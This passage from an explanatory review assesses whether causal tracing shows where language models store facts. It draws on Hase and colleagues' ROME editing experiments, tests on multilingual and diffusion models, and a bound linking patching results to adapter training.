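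The split also does not follow model families neatly. GPT-2 Large showed an early attention effect under restoration, and Llama-3.2-3B depended most on early attention when outputs were set to zero. None of MLP block size, number of heads, attention type or vocabulary size predicted which models would differ.

XGLM is the only model without an early MLP site, either in English or in other languages. Window width alone is unlikely to explain this. A narrow window can miss a mechanism that many layers share, and XGLM's windows covered only 12% of the layers, compared with 21% in the original experiment, but the site did appear in EuroLLM with windows of the same relative width.

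### How early, and at which token

The layer where tracing finds the largest effect varies widely between facts. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) traced 652 facts in GPT-J, which has 28 layers. For many of them, the effect peaked in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, outside layers 4 to 9, which methods for changing facts usually target.

Their appendix shows that the choice of window moves these peaks. A ten-layer window plotted at layer 5 covers layers 1 to 10, but one plotted at layer 1 is cut off and covers only layers 1 to 5, so layer 5 has an advantage over layers 1 to 4 even for a fact that depends mostly on layer 1. As Hase and colleagues narrowed the window, peaks moved from layer 5 towards layer 1, and from layer 24 towards layer 28. A peak in the "early-to-middle" layers of a wide-window plot can therefore come from the very first layers.

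The multilingual models vary too. In mT5, the early site covers all the encoder layers. In Park and Jo's experiments, a window of ten covers about a third of the network, so the experiments can distinguish early layers from late ones but not from middle ones.

Models that process text in both directions are the most informative about which token matters. In GPT-2 XL, the subject's last token is the first position where the model has access to the whole name, so its importance is partly a consequence of the architecture. In masked diffusion models such as LLaDA and Dream, every token of the name can receive information from all the others, but both models still showed the strongest early effect at the name's last token. LLaDA is the better test because its developers trained it from scratch, while Dream started from the weights of Qwen2.5, a left-to-right model.

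The exceptions include DiffuGPT-m, the smallest diffusion model that Park and Jo tested, where the effect peaked at the subject's first token, and mT5, where the first token was only slightly less important than the last. In both models, the effect stayed within the subject. The original contrast between the last and middle tokens of a name also nearly vanishes or reverses when the metric is the logit difference.

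### Testing storage by editing

If tracing reveals which weights store a fact, changing those weights should be the best way to change the fact. Meng and colleagues' editing method, ROME, relies on this idea and makes a small change to the weights of one MLP block so that the subject's last token triggers a new answer. Hase and colleagues tested whether ROME works best in the layers where tracing locates the fact.

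For each of the 652 facts, they measured the tracing effect at each layer with noise and a window of five, and took the largest value over all tokens. They then used ROME to insert a false answer at one of nine layers and scored the result as

rewrite score = (p after − p before) / (1 − p before),

where p is the probability of the false answer. Raising it from 0.02 to 0.95, for example, scores 0.93 / 0.98 = 0.95.

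The correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13 at layer 6, the usual choice for GPT-J, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

These percentages are less dramatic than they look. ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last. The prediction errors that Hase and colleagues report imply that the scores had a standard deviation of about 0.32. Since eight of the nine layers scored near 0.98, the last must have scored close to zero to produce that spread. ROME fails there because it changes the output at the subject, and no attention block remains after the last layer to carry the change to the end of the prompt. Most of the 94.7% therefore reflects the difference between the last layer and the others, among which there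 was little variation for tracing to explain.

The negative result holds despite this objection, because it also appears on measures where the layer explains less of the variance and tracing could explain more. For whether an edit also worked on paraphrases, the layer explained only 27.9% of the variance, and tracing still added just 2.4 percentage points. Tracing also failed to predict editing success when the edits used fine-tuning instead of ROME, or when facts were located by setting activations to zero.

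A mismatch in patch size doesn't explain this either. Tracing with a window of ten gave nearly identical results. Editing the same five layers that the tracing window restored did not help, and neither did restricting the analysis to the 74 facts whose effects were concentrated in a few layers.

Hase and colleagues next changed the editing task step by step to make it more like tracing. Their example is a prompt about where the Autonomous University of Madrid is located.

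| Task | Prompt | Aim of the edit | Most that tracing added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error Injection | Normal | Make "Sweden" more likely | 0.2 points |
| Tracing Reversal | Normal | Make the noisy run's answer more likely | 1.5 points |
| Fact Erasure | Normal | Make "Spain" less likely | 0.3 points |
| Fact Amplification | Normal | Make "Spain" more likely | 1.1 points |
| Fact Forcing | Noisy | Make "Spain" more likely | 3.2 points |

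Tracing helps most in Fact Forcing, where the edit has to overcome the same noise that tracing uses. This suggests that tracing partly measures how to repair a noisy prompt. Even there, knowing the layer is far more useful than knowing the tracing effect. The Fact Erasure result is the most damaging to the storage claim, since finding where a fact is stored should help most with removing it.

### Why an edit can work in the wrong place

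Hase and colleagues suggest an explanation: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Because the residual stream is a sum, an edit in one layer can outweigh what other layers write. Suppose the MLP blocks of layers 16 to 20 together add 4 to the logit difference favouring "Spain" over "Sweden". An edit to layer 6 that subtracts 10 makes the model answer "Sweden", even though layers 16 to 20 still store the fact and layer 6 never did. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that later layers normally depend on receiving the right information from earlier ones, which is a difficulty for this explanation.

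If they are right, a successful edit is weak evidence that the edited weights held the original fact. Niu and colleagues add that the edit may not replace much of the fact. After they used ROME to make GPT-2 XL recommend a lawyer for a "toothache", the model still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain". They conclude that MLP weights store patterns of token expression, not knowledge. The example shows that ROME inserted a narrow association, as expected from a method that ties the new answer to the subject's last token, but it is weaker evidence about what the weights contained before the edit.

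Park and Jo compared layers after averaging over facts, while Hase and colleagues compared facts at a given layer, so their results can differ without contradicting each other. In LLaDA, Park and Jo found that the layers with larger tracing effects were also the better ones to edit, with a rank correlation of 0.98. In Dream the correlation was only 0.33, because editing worked well over a much broader range of layers. Average tracing effects and average editing success can agree across layers even if a fact's own tracing peak is useless for choosing where to edit it. This could happen if layer 5 were the best place to edit every fact and tracing peaks were scattered from layer 1 to layer 9. Because the two models differed, Park and Jo chose their editing layers by direct measurement.

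### Locating a behaviour and training it

Hase and colleagues argue that causal tracing is still useful. Tracing shows which activations carry information about a fact, while editing shows where changing the weights works best, and the two locations can differ. Saynova and colleagues make the same argument.

Asiaee gives a formal version for fine-tuned models. Suppose that copying a specialist's activations into a base model at a set of components S reproduces most of what fine-tuning added, and that a researcher now wants to train an adapter at S instead. If some adapter there comes within ε of the patched model's outputs, its expected loss is at most

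specialist's expected loss + L · (δ + ε),

where δ is the average distance between the outputs of the patched model and the specialist, and L limits how fast the loss can change with the outputs. Patching results bear only on δ, while ε depends on what the adapter can learn. With L = 1, a set with δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.40 has a worse guarantee than one with δ = 0.20 and ε = 0.10, although it is the better set by patching. The formula gives only an upper limit, so it can't prove that the second set trains better.

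In the experiments, patching five components recovered over 90% of the specialist's improvement on two subjects. But when Asiaee compared adapters with the same number of parameters, their performance depended on more than their placement.

The defence is convincing, but it weakens the storage claim further. If tracing and editing are used to answer different questions, ROME's success can't confirm that tracing found where a fact is stored. A more direct test would copy weights between models. Asiaee describes earlier work that copied fine-tuned parameter values into a base model to see which of them transferred a new skill. Doing the same with a model that has just learned a single fact would show which changed weights are enough to produce that fact, though not whether the model needs all of them.

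### A verdict on each part

The best-supported part of the claim is the role of the subject's last token, which holds across most of the models. Even in DiffuGPT-m, where the tracing effect peaks elsewhere, edits work best at that token. For bidirectional models, it is safer to say only that recall happens within the subject.

There is good evidence that MLP blocks matter more than attention in GPT-2 XL and most Llama models under noise corruption. This doesn't hold for all transformers, given the results for XGLM and the early attention effects in Qwen. But even in the Qwen-based models, holding MLP outputs at their corrupted values removed most of the effect of a restored state, so attention doesn't simply take the place of MLP blocks in those models.

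The evidence on depth supports the claim that the average fact is recalled before the upper layers. It doesn't show that recall happens in a particular band of middle layers, because individual facts vary too much and the patching windows are too wide.

No one has proven that those weights store the facts. Tracing never tested this, and successful edits can't confirm it because they work in so many layers. Hase and colleagues haven't refuted it either, because an edit to one block can easily override a fact stored in another.
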